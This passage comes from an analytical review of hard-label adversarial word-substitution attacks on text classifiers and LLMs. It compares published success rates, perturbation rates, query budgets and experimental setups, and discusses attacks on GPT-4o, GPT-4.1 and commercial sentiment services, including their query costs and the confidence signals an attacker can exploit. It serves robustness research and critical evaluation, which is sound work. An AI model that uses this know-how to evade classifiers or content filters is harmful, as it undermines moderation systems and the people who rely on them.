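| MR | 100 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MR | 150 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| IMDB | 400 | 49 | 30 | 43 | 38 | 9 |
| IMDB | 700 | 43 | 21 | 23 | 30 | 8 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 40 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 8 |

LBA changes the fewest words at every budget, and its lead is largest when queries are scarce. Tripling the budget on MR reduces the number of words changed by less than half a word for LBA and by about two for HQA-Attack. With 150 queries, LBA changes only half a word fewer than HQA-Attack, the next best attack, and both score 0.874 on similarity.

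The older attacks come even closer to LBA on WordLSTM, an easier victim. On IMDB, LBA changes about four words with 400 queries, while TextHoaxer changes 19. With 1,000 queries, LBA still changes about four and HQA-Attack changes fewer than five. LBA's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs fewer queries to find an adversarial text with few changes, though on BERT the other attacks are still far behind after 1,000 queries.

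Guo and colleagues say that, on the smallest query budgets, LBA cuts the share of changed words by an average of 56% relative to the second-best attack. But in their BERT results, where TextHoaxer is second on all four datasets, the average reduction is 50%, ranging from 35% on MR to 70% on IMDB.

The HLBB column looks wrong. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye and colleagues also gave HLBB 1,000 queries per IMDB review, and it changed 5.6% of the words, or 12 per review instead of 40. The gap is similar on WordLSTM (4.5% against 14.3%) and WordCNN (4.5% against 10.8%). Restoring original words takes at most two queries per changed word, and in HLBB's own ablation it was enough to bring the rate down to 6%. Guo and colleagues may therefore have skipped that step or cut it short in their HLBB run.

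HQA-Attack does much worse on BERT here than in its own paper, and so does TextHoaxer, which changed 8.8% of the words on IMDB with 1,000 queries instead of 5.2%. On WordLSTM, the same two attacks did better than in the earlier papers (3.4% instead of 4.2%, and 2.2% instead of 3.2%). A faulty baseline setup could explain the BERT results and would inflate LBA's lead, but it should have hurt the attacks on WordLSTM too.

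A more likely reason is that the experiments used different copies of BERT. Guo and colleagues took theirs from the TextAttack library, while most earlier experiments used the models that Maheshwary and colleagues had released. The library's version seems harder to fool, since random synonyms flipped the label of 93.3% of IMDB reviews, compared with 99.9% in the earlier tests. If so, LBA's 3.7% on IMDB is a better result than HQA-Attack's 3.6%.

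### PivotAttack with 100 queries

Liang and colleagues compare eight attacks, including VIWHard, a 2025 attack that trains its own model to identify important words. Maheshwary and colleagues would exclude VIWHard because it relies on a substitute model.

| Attack | MR: success | MR: words changed | SNLI: success | SNLI: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 47.5% | 5.9% | 25.8% | 7.9% |
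| HyGloadAttack | 41.3% | 5.7% | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| LimeAttack | 40.1% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 8.0% |
| TextHacker | 38.5% | 6.2% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| LeapAttack | 37.6% | 5.0% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 37.0% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 7.7% |
| HLBB | 36.6% | 5.3% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| VIWHard | 36.3% | 5.5% | 24.1% | 7.8% |

PivotAttack's six-point lead on MR is too large to be due to chance, but its 0.3-point lead on SNLI amounts to only about three of the 891 texts that BERT classified correctly.

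Many of PivotAttack's other leads are just as small. Liang and colleagues tested five small classifiers (WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT) on five datasets, for 25 comparisons. PivotAttack came first in 21, tied in three and lost one, to HyGloadAttack on Amazon reviews with BERT. In ten of the 21 wins, the margin was under one percentage point. The larger margins are mostly on MR and SST-2, which have the shortest texts. This fits an attack that uses up to 80 of its 100 queries to choose words, since shorter texts have fewer words to choose from.

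More queries should help PivotAttack. Liang and colleagues plot its success on MR and SST-2 for budgets from 50 to 500 queries and report that it stays ahead throughout. In their two ablations, however, its success on Yelp and MR was slightly lower with 300 queries than with 100. The 100-query ablation used WordLSTM as the victim model, but they don't name the victim for the 300-query one. If it was also WordLSTM, tripling the budget brought no gain.

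Under such a tight limit, the perturbation rate is a poor measure of an attack's quality. MR sentences average 18 words by Liang and colleagues' count, so most successes must involve a single change, and the rate then depends on sentence length. One changed word is 5% of a 20-word sentence and 5.9% of a 17-word one. PivotAttack's higher rate on MR may only mean that it also fooled BERT on shorter sentences.

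The limit may also explain why all eight attacks are within four points of each other on SNLI. If the rate covers only the hypothesis, changing one word stays within 10% only when the hypothesis has at least ten words. SNLI hypotheses average eight, so in most of them an attack could not change even one word without exceeding the limit. Success is higher on MNLI (38% to 55%), where hypotheses are a little longer, which fits this explanation. Liang and colleagues may instead divide by the combined length of the premise and hypothesis. They give the average SNLI length as 20 words, and 7.9% of 20 is 1.6 words.

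### Earlier comparisons

The first hard-label results had no query limit. Maheshwary and colleagues compared HLBB with TextFooler, which sees the model's scores, and HLBB mostly won:

| Dataset | TextFooler: accuracy after attack | HLBB: accuracy after attack | TextFooler: words changed | HLBB: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
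| SNLI | 4.0% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 16.7% |

"Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting" states that HLBB reduces both after-attack accuracy and the share of changed words by at least 32% on every dataset and model. Its SNLI results for BERT contradict this, since TextFooler left the model with lower accuracy than HLBB did, and HLBB cut the share of changed words by only a tenth.

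HLBB probably does better than TextFooler, despite having less information, because it uses far more queries. By the averages given earlier, it needs about 17 times as many on MR and 14 times as many on IMDB.

Ye and colleagues then argued in *TextHoaxer* that real services would not allow so many queries, and set a budget of 1,000. *HQA-Attack* later used the same budget with two more attacks. Each table cell gives the share of words changed, then the similarity.

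| Attack | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 14.5% / 62.5% | 5.6% / 83.2% | 18.5% / 35.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% / 67.3% | 5.2% / 84.7% | 16.6% / 38.7% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% / 61.6% | 5.0% / 84.0% | 19.9% / 35.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% / 74.2% | 3.6% / 89.2% | 16.0% / 54.2% |

TextHoaxer changes fewer words than HLBB. The difference is about half a word on MR, less than one word on IMDB and a sixth of a word on SNLI. TextHoaxer also changed fewer words at smaller query budgets. Ye and colleagues tested 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries against WordLSTM on IMDB, and the result held at each budget.

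HQA-Attack improves most clearly on similarity, which is seven points higher than TextHoaxer's on MR and more than 15 points higher on SNLI, with almost the same number of changed words. The comparison has two weaknesses, though. First, *HQA-Attack* seems to reuse earlier figures for HLBB and TextHoaxer instead of running those attacks again. Its BERT figures for them exactly match those in *TextHoaxer*, and its WordCNN figures for them on IMDB repeat the earlier ones for WordLSTM. If the runs were not new, these attacks probably didn't start from the same altered texts as HQA-Attack. Second, the LeapAttack baseline looks weak on BERT, as it did on WordCNN. It changed 14.6% of the words on MR here but only 10.4% in its own paper.

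The LeapAttack experiments, in which Ye and colleagues let three attacks run until they converged, show most clearly how the ranking depends on the budget. Each cell gives the average number of queries, then the share of words changed.

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1,905 / 13.4% | 800 / 11.8% | 750 / 10.4% |
| AG News | 7,137 / 12.8% | 1,400 / 15.7% | 2,572 / 10.9% |
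| Yahoo | 6,263 / 5.9% | 1,500 / 6.7% | 1,812 / 4.9% |
| Yelp | 10,431 / 7.1% | 1,381 / 9.3% | 2,908 / 6.0% |
| IMDB | 10,004 / 3.3% | 1,416 / 4.9% | 2,795 / 2.9% |

LeapAttack converges with 2.5 to 3.6 times fewer queries than HLBB and still changes fewer words. On IMDB, it uses about 7,200 fewer queries per review and changes about one fewer word.

TextHoaxer beats HLBB on all five datasets when both stop at 1,000 queries, but HLBB overtakes it on four of them if allowed more queries. TextHoaxer stops improving at around 1,400 queries on the longer texts, while HLBB keeps finding better synonyms for thousands more. An attacker who pays for queries would prefer TextHoaxer, and one with unlimited access would get better texts from HLBB.

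LeapAttack was already ahead when TextHoaxer converged. LeapAttack had changed 12.4% of the words after 1,400 queries on AG News and 4.2% after 1,416 queries on IMDB. TextHoaxer led only in similarity on Yahoo, by half a point after 1,500 queries.

Yu and colleagues used 2,000 queries for classification and 500 for entailment, and applied their 25% limit on changed words. In this test, PSO and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues have access to the model's scores. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of words changed.

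| Attack | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, with scores | 65.6% / 10.9% | 50.9% / 5.0% | 67.2% / 14.6% |
| PSO, with scores | 74.4% / 10.7% | 60.3% / 3.7% | 70.7% / 15.0% |
| HLBB | 65.8% / 11.4% | 77.0% / 4.8% | 57.2% / 14.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 67.1% / 11.1% | 78.8% / 5.1% | 61.0% / 14.1% |
| TextHacker | 73.1% / 11.4% | 81.5% / 3.4% | 70.3% / 15.0% |

Scores help on short texts, where the score-based PSO does slightly better than TextHacker. On IMDB, all three label-only attacks beat both score-based attacks, which often run out of queries on long reviews. When Yu and colleagues tried larger query budgets on IMDB, the success rates of the two score-based attacks rose fast but stayed below TextHacker's.

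TextHacker has a lower perturbation rate than HLBB and TextHoaxer only on IMDB. On MR it changes as many words as HLBB, and on SNLI it changes more. Its main advantage on short texts is a higher success rate, probably in large part because it starts its search differently. HLBB and TextHoaxer start the same way, and their success rates are within four points of each other in all three columns. TextHacker starts by redrawing the whole text at random until the label flips, so it can reach combinations of synonyms that the other two miss at this stage.

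### Soft-label attacks that see only labels

Several papers include soft-label attacks as baselines, but they run them in very different ways. Guo and colleagues give TextFooler and TextBugger (another attack that ranks words by importance) the scores they were built to use. Both Ye papers withhold the scores and start every attack from the same altered text. With 1,000 queries, these were the shares of words changed in the TextHoaxer experiments:

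| Attack | MR | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.3% | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| PWWS | 16.1% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| TextBugger | 15.1% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 15.1% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| HLBB | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% | 15.8% | 5.2% |

The baselines in the first four rows show roughly what an attacker gets from a random start followed by an uninformed search. They aren't evidence that soft-label attacks are weak, because without scores these attacks have little basis for ranking words. DeepWordBug was designed to misspell words, and Ye and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it.

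HLBB was designed to use only labels, yet with 1,000 queries it barely beats the four adapted attacks on AG News and IMDB. On IMDB with WordCNN, it changes slightly more words than TextBugger (4.5% against 4.3%). This fits the earlier estimate that 1,000 queries cover less than one full generation of HLBB's search with 50-word synonym sets. With 10,004 queries, it changes 3.3% of the words on IMDB, while the four adapted attacks change 5.2% to 5.9%.

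TextFooler usually flips fewer labels than the random start when any number of words may be changed, even though it uses the classifier's scores. Guo and colleagues found this in 35 of 36 tests, which covered three victim models (including BERT), four datasets and three query budgets. The exception was WordCNN on AG News with 300 queries, where TextFooler succeeded on 89.2% of texts and the random start on 88.3%.

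### Why entailment has high rates and low similarity

SNLI has the highest perturbation rates of the usual datasets mainly because its hypotheses are short. A hypothesis of average length has eight words, so the lowest rate an attack can reach on it is 12.5%, by changing one word.

The lowest possible average perturbation rate is higher than 12.5%, because the shortest hypotheses raise the average more than the longest ones lower it. For example, if an attacker changes one word in each of three hypotheses with 4, 8 and 12 words, the rates are 25%, 12.5% and 8.3%. Their average is 15.3%, although the average length is eight words. The reported averages for HQA-Attack and LeapAttack on SNLI are both about 16%, so nearly all of their successful attacks may change only one word. Small differences between attacks on this dataset could come from a few very short hypotheses.

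For the same reason, multiplying an average rate by an average length gives only a rough number of words, such as 1.2 for the three hypotheses above, when the true number is 1. The estimate can also be too low if an attack fails on short texts. Maheshwary and colleagues list PSO's rate on SNLI as 11.7%, which would be less than one word per hypothesis. That is possible only because PSO succeeded on just 78.9% of the texts, presumably including most of the longer ones.

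High rates don't fully explain the low similarity scores. In the LeapAttack experiments, some attacks changed about 16% of the words on other datasets too, and similarity was much higher there:

| Dataset | Attack | Words changed | Words per text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextHoaxer | 15.7% | 6.8 | 63.8% |
| MR | TextFooler, labels only | 16.3% | 3.3 | 57.1% |
| SNLI | TextHoaxer | 16.4% | 1.3 | 38.9% |

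After seven substitutions in a 43-word news item, the unchanged words usually still make the topic clear. An SNLI hypothesis comes from an image caption and often has only one subject and one action. If the attacker replaces the noun, little else in the sentence indicates what it was about.

The choice of synonym also matters more when the attacker replaces only one word. HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 54.2% on SNLI with 16.0% of words changed, so the older attacks' scores of 35% to 39% are partly due to poor substitutes. These scores may not reflect what a reader would notice.

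### Why one paper's results can't be ranked against another's

Almost every comparison includes HLBB, so its results are a good way to test how much the experimental setup matters. Each result in this table gives the success rate, then the share of words changed, for an attack on BERT.

| Experiment | Queries per text | Synonyms per word | Limit on changes | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
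| Maheshwary and colleagues | no fixed limit | 50 | 25% | 91.4% / 10.7% | 98.9% / 3.1% | 94.8% / 16.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, TextHoaxer | 1,000 | 50 | none | 98.8% / 14.5% | 99.9% / 5.6% | 98.5% / 18.5% |
| Ye and colleagues, LeapAttack | until convergence | 50 | none | 98.8% / 13.4% | 99.9% / 3.3% | 98.5% / 18.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 (SNLI: 500) | 4 | under 25% | 65.8% / 11.4% | 77.0% / 4.8% | 57.2% / 14.0% |
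| Guo and colleagues | 150 (IMDB: 1,000) | not stated | none | 94.6% / 24.1% | 93.3% / 18.8% | not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 | 50 for PivotAttack | about 10% | 36.6% / 5.3% | not tested | 23.6% / 7.9% |

On MR alone, HLBB's success rate ranges from 37% to 99% and its perturbation rate from 5% to 24%. These ranges are wider than the gaps between most attacks within any one paper.

The query budget's effect is easiest to isolate because the two Ye papers use nearly the same setup. Letting HLBB run to convergence instead of stopping it at 1,000 queries lowers the perturbation rate from 14.5% to 13.4% on MR and from 5.6% to 3.3% on IMDB. On SNLI the rate falls by only 0.3 points because there is little to search.

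HLBB's own paper reports a still lower 10.7% on MR. The query budget can't explain the difference, because HLBB had already converged at 13.4%. Part of the gap comes from the limits on changed words, since discarding texts with more than 25% of their words changed lowers the average of those that remain. But the discarded texts can't account for the whole gap. HLBB succeeded on 91.4% of the texts with the limits and 98.8% without, so the limits remove at most about 7.5% of the successes. To raise the average from 10.7% to 13.4%, those texts would need an average of 47% of their words changed, and most starting texts have fewer changed than that even before restoration. The rest of the gap may come from the cap on the random start, which leaves the search with fewer bad substitutes to remove.

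The limits hardly matter on IMDB, where few finished texts have perturbation rates near 25%. HLBB's own paper and the LeapAttack experiments report similar rates for HLBB on this dataset, 3.1% and 3.3%.

HLBB's success rate on IMDB is 98.9% in its own paper and 77.0% in the tests of Yu and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the difference in synonym sets. With four synonyms per word instead of 50, the attacker often has no substitute that moves the text across the decision boundary. This difference can't explain why HLBB's success fell further with a smaller population, however. The perturbation limit isn't the cause of the gap, since it is about 25% in both papers, and a budget of 2,000 queries is enough to find a first adversarial example and restore most of its words.

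On SNLI, the treatment of texts at exactly 25% matters as well. An attacker can change two words in an eight-word hypothesis under the rule of Maheshwary and colleagues, but only one under that of Yu and colleagues. Suppose that four of the eight words have full synonym sets. Under the stricter rule, with four synonyms each, there are 4 × 4 = 16 permitted texts. With 50 synonyms each and up to two changes, there are

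4 × 50 + 6 × 50² = 15,200.

Success falls from 94.8% to 57.2% in the stricter test, which is not surprising under these conditions. HLBB's perturbation rate also falls, from 16.7% to 14.0%, but only because hypotheses that needed two changes no longer count.

Success rates can differ between experiments even when the query budget is the same and the limits are similar. With 100 queries on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of texts in its own paper and 40.1% in the tests of Liang and colleagues. The rates for HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker differed by about as much, from around 27% in the first paper to between 37% and 39% in the second. Since all five rates increased by about the same amount, the difference must come from the setup, perhaps from the victim model or the choice of texts. LimeAttack led the other four by two to three points in the first paper and two to four in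 the second, which is some evidence that comparisons within a paper are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The papers may calculate success rates differently. The formula in *LimeAttack* divides by the number of texts in the dataset, while most papers divide by the number that the victim model classified correctly. Taken literally, the formula also counts texts that the model misclassified before the attack as successes. With BERT at 85% accuracy on MR, this could raise the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, although LimeAttack's published rates are lower than those of Liang and colleagues.

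Similarity scores can't be compared between papers either. For LeapAttack's texts on MR, Ye and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.68 with 10.4% of words changed, while Guo and colleagues measured 0.87 with 14.7% changed, even though changing more words should lower the score. Both groups report using the Universal Sentence Encoder, but they may have used different versions or scaled its output differently.

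No published test includes both LBA and PivotAttack. With 100 queries on MR, LBA succeeds on 93.6% of texts and changes 12.4% of the words, while PivotAttack succeeds on 47.5% and changes 5.9%. These numbers are hardly comparable, because the results for LeapAttack, which both papers test, also differ widely. LeapAttack succeeds on 93.6% of texts and changes 17.0% of the words in the LBA paper, but succeeds on 37.6% and changes 5.0% in the PivotAttack paper.

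If papers plotted the share of texts that an attack fools with at most 5%, 10% or 25% of the words changed, readers could apply any limit themselves, which would remove much of this problem. Guo and colleagues publish similar curves for their smallest budgets, but these cover only the successful attacks. Multiplying the value at 10% by the success rate would give a figure closer to the one Liang and colleagues report, though the two papers still differ in their victim models and test texts.

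## Commercial services and large language models as targets

Nearly all the results so far come from classifiers that researchers ran on their own machines. A few experiments attack commercial sentiment services or large language models prompted to classify texts. Most of these tests are small, and the models they use are old as of December 2026.

### What changes when a language model classifies

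A BERT classifier has one output for each class and normally gives the same text the same label. A large language model generates its answer as text, and the prompt defines the classes. Liang and colleagues prompt Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 to classify a review as negative or positive by responding with only 0 or 1. For Yahoo questions, they list ten numbered topics in the prompt, give some examples and request a single digit.

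A large language model may give an answer that isn't on the list of permitted labels. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answers "Happy" when the permitted emotions include "Joy" but not "Happy". They define success as any change in the answer, so a change from "Joy" to "Happy" would apparently count even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. Models also refuse to classify some texts, and Liang and colleagues leave these texts out of their results.

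A language model's answers can vary between runs because it usually draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. A lower "temperature" makes the most likely word even more likely to be drawn. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the two open models they attack, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 55% and "negative" 45% then answers "positive" about 88% of the time. The other 12% of its answers could be mistaken for successful attacks.

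These errors matter because the attacker keeps whichever text flips the label. If each query has a 2% chance of returning a wrong label at random, the chance of at least one in 50 queries is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

Most texts are probably far enough from the decision boundary for the real error rate to be lower. Querying the final text several more times would show whether the flip is stable, but Guo and colleagues don't describe such a check. Random answers can also hurt the attacker. If the model returns the correct label by chance when the attacker restores a word, the attacker may keep an unnecessary substitution.

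### Chat models from LLaMA 2 to GPT-4.1

Guo and colleagues attacked LLaMA 2, Vicuna (a chat model built on LLaMA) and a model they call GPT-4o. They used 500 reviews each from MR and Yelp, and allowed 50 queries per MR review and 200 per Yelp review. The table includes their BERT results for the same query budgets. "Best older attack" means whichever of TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack changed the fewest words.

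| Victim model | MR: success | MR: words changed, LBA | MR: best older attack | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed, LBA | Yelp: best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 97% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | about 89% | 14.9% | 21.0% | about 63% | 12.9% | 27.9% |
| Vicuna | at least 90% | 11.4% | 14.8% | about 74% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | about 71% | 19.8% | 31.8% | about 51% | 22.3% | 31.4% |

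The success rates again depend only on the shared random start, which fails most often against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's label stayed the same for about half of the Yelp reviews, even though the attacker could change any number of words. When LBA succeeded, it changed about 34 words in an average-length review, so the new label may sometimes be correct. One example that fooled LLaMA 2 changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks".

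BERT is easier to fool on long reviews than on short ones, but the three language models are harder to fool on long ones. A long review usually expresses the same opinion several times, and the larger models may be better at recognising that opinion when some of the wording is odd.

Guo and colleagues give the full name of the OpenAI model they attacked as GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, which is a text-to-speech model. They probably copied the wrong name, and the target could have been either GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini.

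Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a prompt that asks the model to choose from a list of categories. One dataset has tweets with six emotions, and the other, SST5, has film reviews with five grades of sentiment from "very negative" to "very positive". They don't say how many texts they attacked. Against GPT-4o, the results were:

| Attack | Emotion: success | Emotion: average queries | SST5: success | SST5: average queries |
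|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | 32.4% | 6.8 | 36.3% | 6.9 |
| LeapAttack | 30.3% | 6.7 | 36.2% | 7.1 |
| LimeAttack | 23.1% | 26.0 | 31.1% | 25.5 |

In seven queries, HQA-Attack and LeapAttack can hardly have done more than their random start and a few restorations, so these figures don't show how well either would do with a larger budget. Fine-grained classes also make success easier, since a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success. The GPT-4.1 results for these two attacks are less reliable because their success rates, similarity scores and query counts are identical on both datasets, which suggests a copying error.

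Wang and colleagues' own attack, TDOA, fooled GPT-4o on 40.8% of the tweets and GPT-4.1 on 50.3%, with one query per text. That count excludes the 50 texts that the victim labels beforehand, which the attacker uses to train a substitute model. Like VIWHard, TDOA breaks Maheshwary and colleagues' rule against substitute models.

*LimeAttack* reports even older tests, on 100 MR reviews with 100 queries per text and the attack's usual 10% limit on changed words. The attack succeeded on 25% of the texts against gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, and on 61% against text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. With only 100 texts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 17% to 35% and 51% to 71%.

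*LimeAttack* concludes from tests on five models that more accurate models are more robust. The two OpenAI models fit this pattern, with original accuracies of 92% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 82% for text-davinci-003. However, the paper's formula implies that the success rates include texts the model misclassified before the attack. If so, lower accuracy by itself raises the success rate, which may explain part of the relationship. Without those texts, the attack would have succeeded on 17 of 92 texts for gpt-3.5-turbo (18%) and 43 of 82 for text-davinci-003 (52%). Both models would look more robust, but the gap between them would remain.

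OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and the newest model tested, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so these tests don't measure how vulnerable the leading models of late 2026 are. If robustness continues to rise with accuracy, newer models should be harder to fool on simple sentiment tasks, but that needs testing.

### Small open models and the effect of fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues tested much smaller models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. They drew 1,000 texts per dataset and allowed 100 queries for each. They also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 for each task. These are the original accuracies and PivotAttack's success rates:

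| Victim model | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: success | Yahoo: accuracy | Yahoo: success | MR: accuracy | MR: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.5% | 9.7% | 79.1% | 39.7% | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 81.7% | 39.8% | 19.6% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | 89.0% | 16.1% | 23.7% | 93.5% | 79.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 3.9% | 64.0% | 46.2% | 97.0% | 32.1% |

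Liang and colleagues present PivotAttack's 93.5% success rate on Yahoo as a sign of how well it works on language models. But Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly before the attack, and random guessing among the ten topics would give 10%. PivotAttack therefore flipped about 222 correct answers out of 1,000 texts. Many of those answers may have been lucky guesses or close to the decision boundary, where almost any change could flip them.

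Fine-tuning roughly halves the attack's success rate on Yahoo and reduces it by about three-quarters on Yelp. The fine-tuned model is harder to fool than BERT on Yelp and MR but easier on Yahoo, where BERT is more accurate. For these small models, training on the task seems to matter more than size. The fine-tuned model's 97.0% accuracy on MR is surprisingly high next to BERT's 85.0%. Some test reviews may have been in its training data, which could make it look more robust than it would be on new reviews.

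PivotAttack had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons on these three victims. The exception was Amazon reviews with the prompted Qwen2.5, where LimeAttack succeeded on 23.7% and PivotAttack on 21.8%. Some of PivotAttack's leads were tiny. On Yelp with the fine-tuned model, it beat LimeAttack and TextHacker by 0.2 percentage points, or about two texts.

### Amazon, Google and Alibaba

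Yu and colleagues attacked Amazon's sentiment service with 20 IMDB reviews and 2,000 queries per review:

| Attack | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 65% | 5.7% | 82.1% | 8.7 |
| TextHoaxer | 65% | 5.2% | 82.2% | 9.3 |
| TextHacker | 75% | 3.1% | 80.9% | 5.7 |

TextHacker led by only two successful attacks, 15 to 13 out of 20 reviews. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is about 51% to 91%, so the test can't show that TextHacker is better at fooling Amazon's service. The perturbation rates are more convincing because they match the larger test on BERT, where TextHacker also changed the fewest words in IMDB reviews. On Amazon's service, TextHacker changed about seven words in a review of average length, while HLBB changed about 12.

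Amazon's service can return "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "mixed", while IMDB has only the labels "positive" and "negative". Yu and colleagues don't explain how they treated the two extra labels. If they counted a change from "positive" to "mixed" as a success, the service was easier to attack than a two-class model.

The Google and Alibaba tests compare how well different attacks improve an adversarial example, and don't report success rates. Liu and colleagues took 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words and allowed 750 queries for each. The HQA-Attack experiments used the same selection rule but allowed only 350 queries. Each table cell gives the share of words changed, then the similarity.

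| Test | Attack | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 queries | TextHoaxer | 8.14% / 74.8% | 6.26% / 77.7% |
| 750 queries | SSPAttack | 7.73% / 80.3% | 6.13% / 84.1% |
| 350 queries | TextHoaxer | 7.18% / 76.1% | 6.19% / 78.3% |
| 350 queries | LeapAttack | 10.70% / 73.2% | 7.20% / 77.7% |
| 350 queries | HQA-Attack | 7.12% / 81.8% | 6.18% / 83.4% |

SSPAttack and HQA-Attack improve similarity by five to six points over TextHoaxer, about as much as on the standard models. They hardly reduce the number of changed words. HQA-Attack's reduction on Alibaba is 0.007 percentage points, which would be less than one word in total across 100 reviews of 25 words each.

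TextHoaxer's two results for Google show how much such tests can vary. It changed more words with 750 queries than with 350, although extra queries should let it change fewer. The two experiments probably used different reviews or starting texts, or Google may have changed its model between them. The results differ by almost one percentage point, which is more than either new attack's advantage over TextHoaxer in words changed.

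### Do real services hide their scores?

Guo and colleagues write that most real services don't provide confidence scores, and Wang and colleagues say the same about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This claim is the usual argument for the hard-label setting, but it isn't true of several of the services in these tests.

Amazon's sentiment service returns a confidence score for each of its four classes. Google's returns a number from −1 to 1 instead of a class, so the experimenters had to convert that score into a label before they could run a hard-label attack. OpenAI's API can optionally return the probabilities of the most likely words in an answer, and this option has worked with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If the prompt asks for a single digit, those probabilities are close to class scores. Anyone who runs one of the open models has full access to it, including its output probabilities.

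The hard-label assumption that attackers can't see a model's probabilities fits some commercial systems better than others. OpenAI's interface for gpt-3.5-turbo didn't return probabilities until December 2023, after the first version of *LimeAttack* appeared. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude models returned only text.

Even when a language model returns only a label, an attacker can prompt it to report its confidence. CE Attack, one of the baselines that Wang and colleagues tested, uses this reported confidence to guide its search. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 58.0% of the emotion tweets with an average of 17 queries, while HQA-Attack succeeded on 32.4% with an average of seven. The reported confidence may not explain the whole gap, because CE Attack also used more queries. Prompting for confidence also makes the distinction between hard-label and soft-label attacks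 less clear for language models than for BERT.

### Quotas and prices

*LimeAttack* justifies its budget of 100 queries by citing a typical limit of 200 calls a minute on Hugging Face's free service. That limit restricts how fast an attacker can send queries, not how many they can send per text. At 200 calls a minute, 100 queries take 30 seconds and 2,000 take ten minutes. Yu and colleagues' attacks on Amazon used up to 2,000 queries each, and all averaged less than ten minutes.

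Prices limit researchers more than they would limit someone attacking a single text. In 2025, Amazon's list price was $0.0001 per 100 characters. An average IMDB review has roughly 1,200 characters, so 2,000 queries would cost about $2.40. Running three attacks on 20 reviews would cost at most about $144, but running them on the usual 1,000 could cost $7,200. This explains why Yu and colleagues tested so few reviews.

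Querying a language model costs far more than running BERT locally, partly because the attacker has to resend the prompt each time, but it isn't necessarily more expensive than querying a sentiment service. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens in 2025. If the review and a short prompt come to 330 tokens, 2,000 queries would cost about $1.30. LBA's smallest IMDB budget of 400 queries would cost about 26 cents, and the 10,004 queries HLBB needed to converge when attacking BERT would cost $6.60. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more, since providers also charge for generated text.

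A stronger reason for small query budgets is that a service may block the attacker. This risk is greatest where the hard-label assumption is most realistic. For example, someone posting to a website with an automatic filter may see only whether the post appears. Each query is then an attempted post, and the site could suspend the account long before the attacker has made 1,000 of them. The Amazon, Google and Alibaba tests don't cover this case, because those services accept any text from a paying customer.

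## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A flipped label shows a fault in the victim model only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. The success rates in earlier sections are based on the assumption that it is. Attackers try to keep the original label correct by using synonym sets and similarity scores, but neither method checks the altered text with a human reader.

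### Seven published examples

The first three examples in this table come from Maheshwary and colleagues' HLBB attacks on BERT, and the other four come from Ye and colleagues' TextHoaxer attacks on WordLSTM.

| Original | Substitute | Predicted label | Has the correct label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "larger ski resorts" | skating | entailment to neutral | Yes |
| "not necessarily for kids" | definitely | negative to positive | No, but the original label is doubtful |
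| "protect my computer" | machinery | technology to music | No |
| "An intense and effective film" | ponderous | positive to negative | Possibly |
| "arctic explorers" | colonist | science to world | Probably not |
| "13 as a fraction" | percentage | mathematics to business | No |
| "Very nice staff" | Rather | positive to negative | No |

The premise of the entailment example is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, which gives no information about skating resorts. Once the hypothesis is about skating, "neutral" is the right answer, so the example doesn't show a fault.

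"Ponderous" is a criticism of a film, while "intense" is usually praise. The altered review still calls the film "effective", so it is mixed, and a reader could reasonably label it positive or negative.

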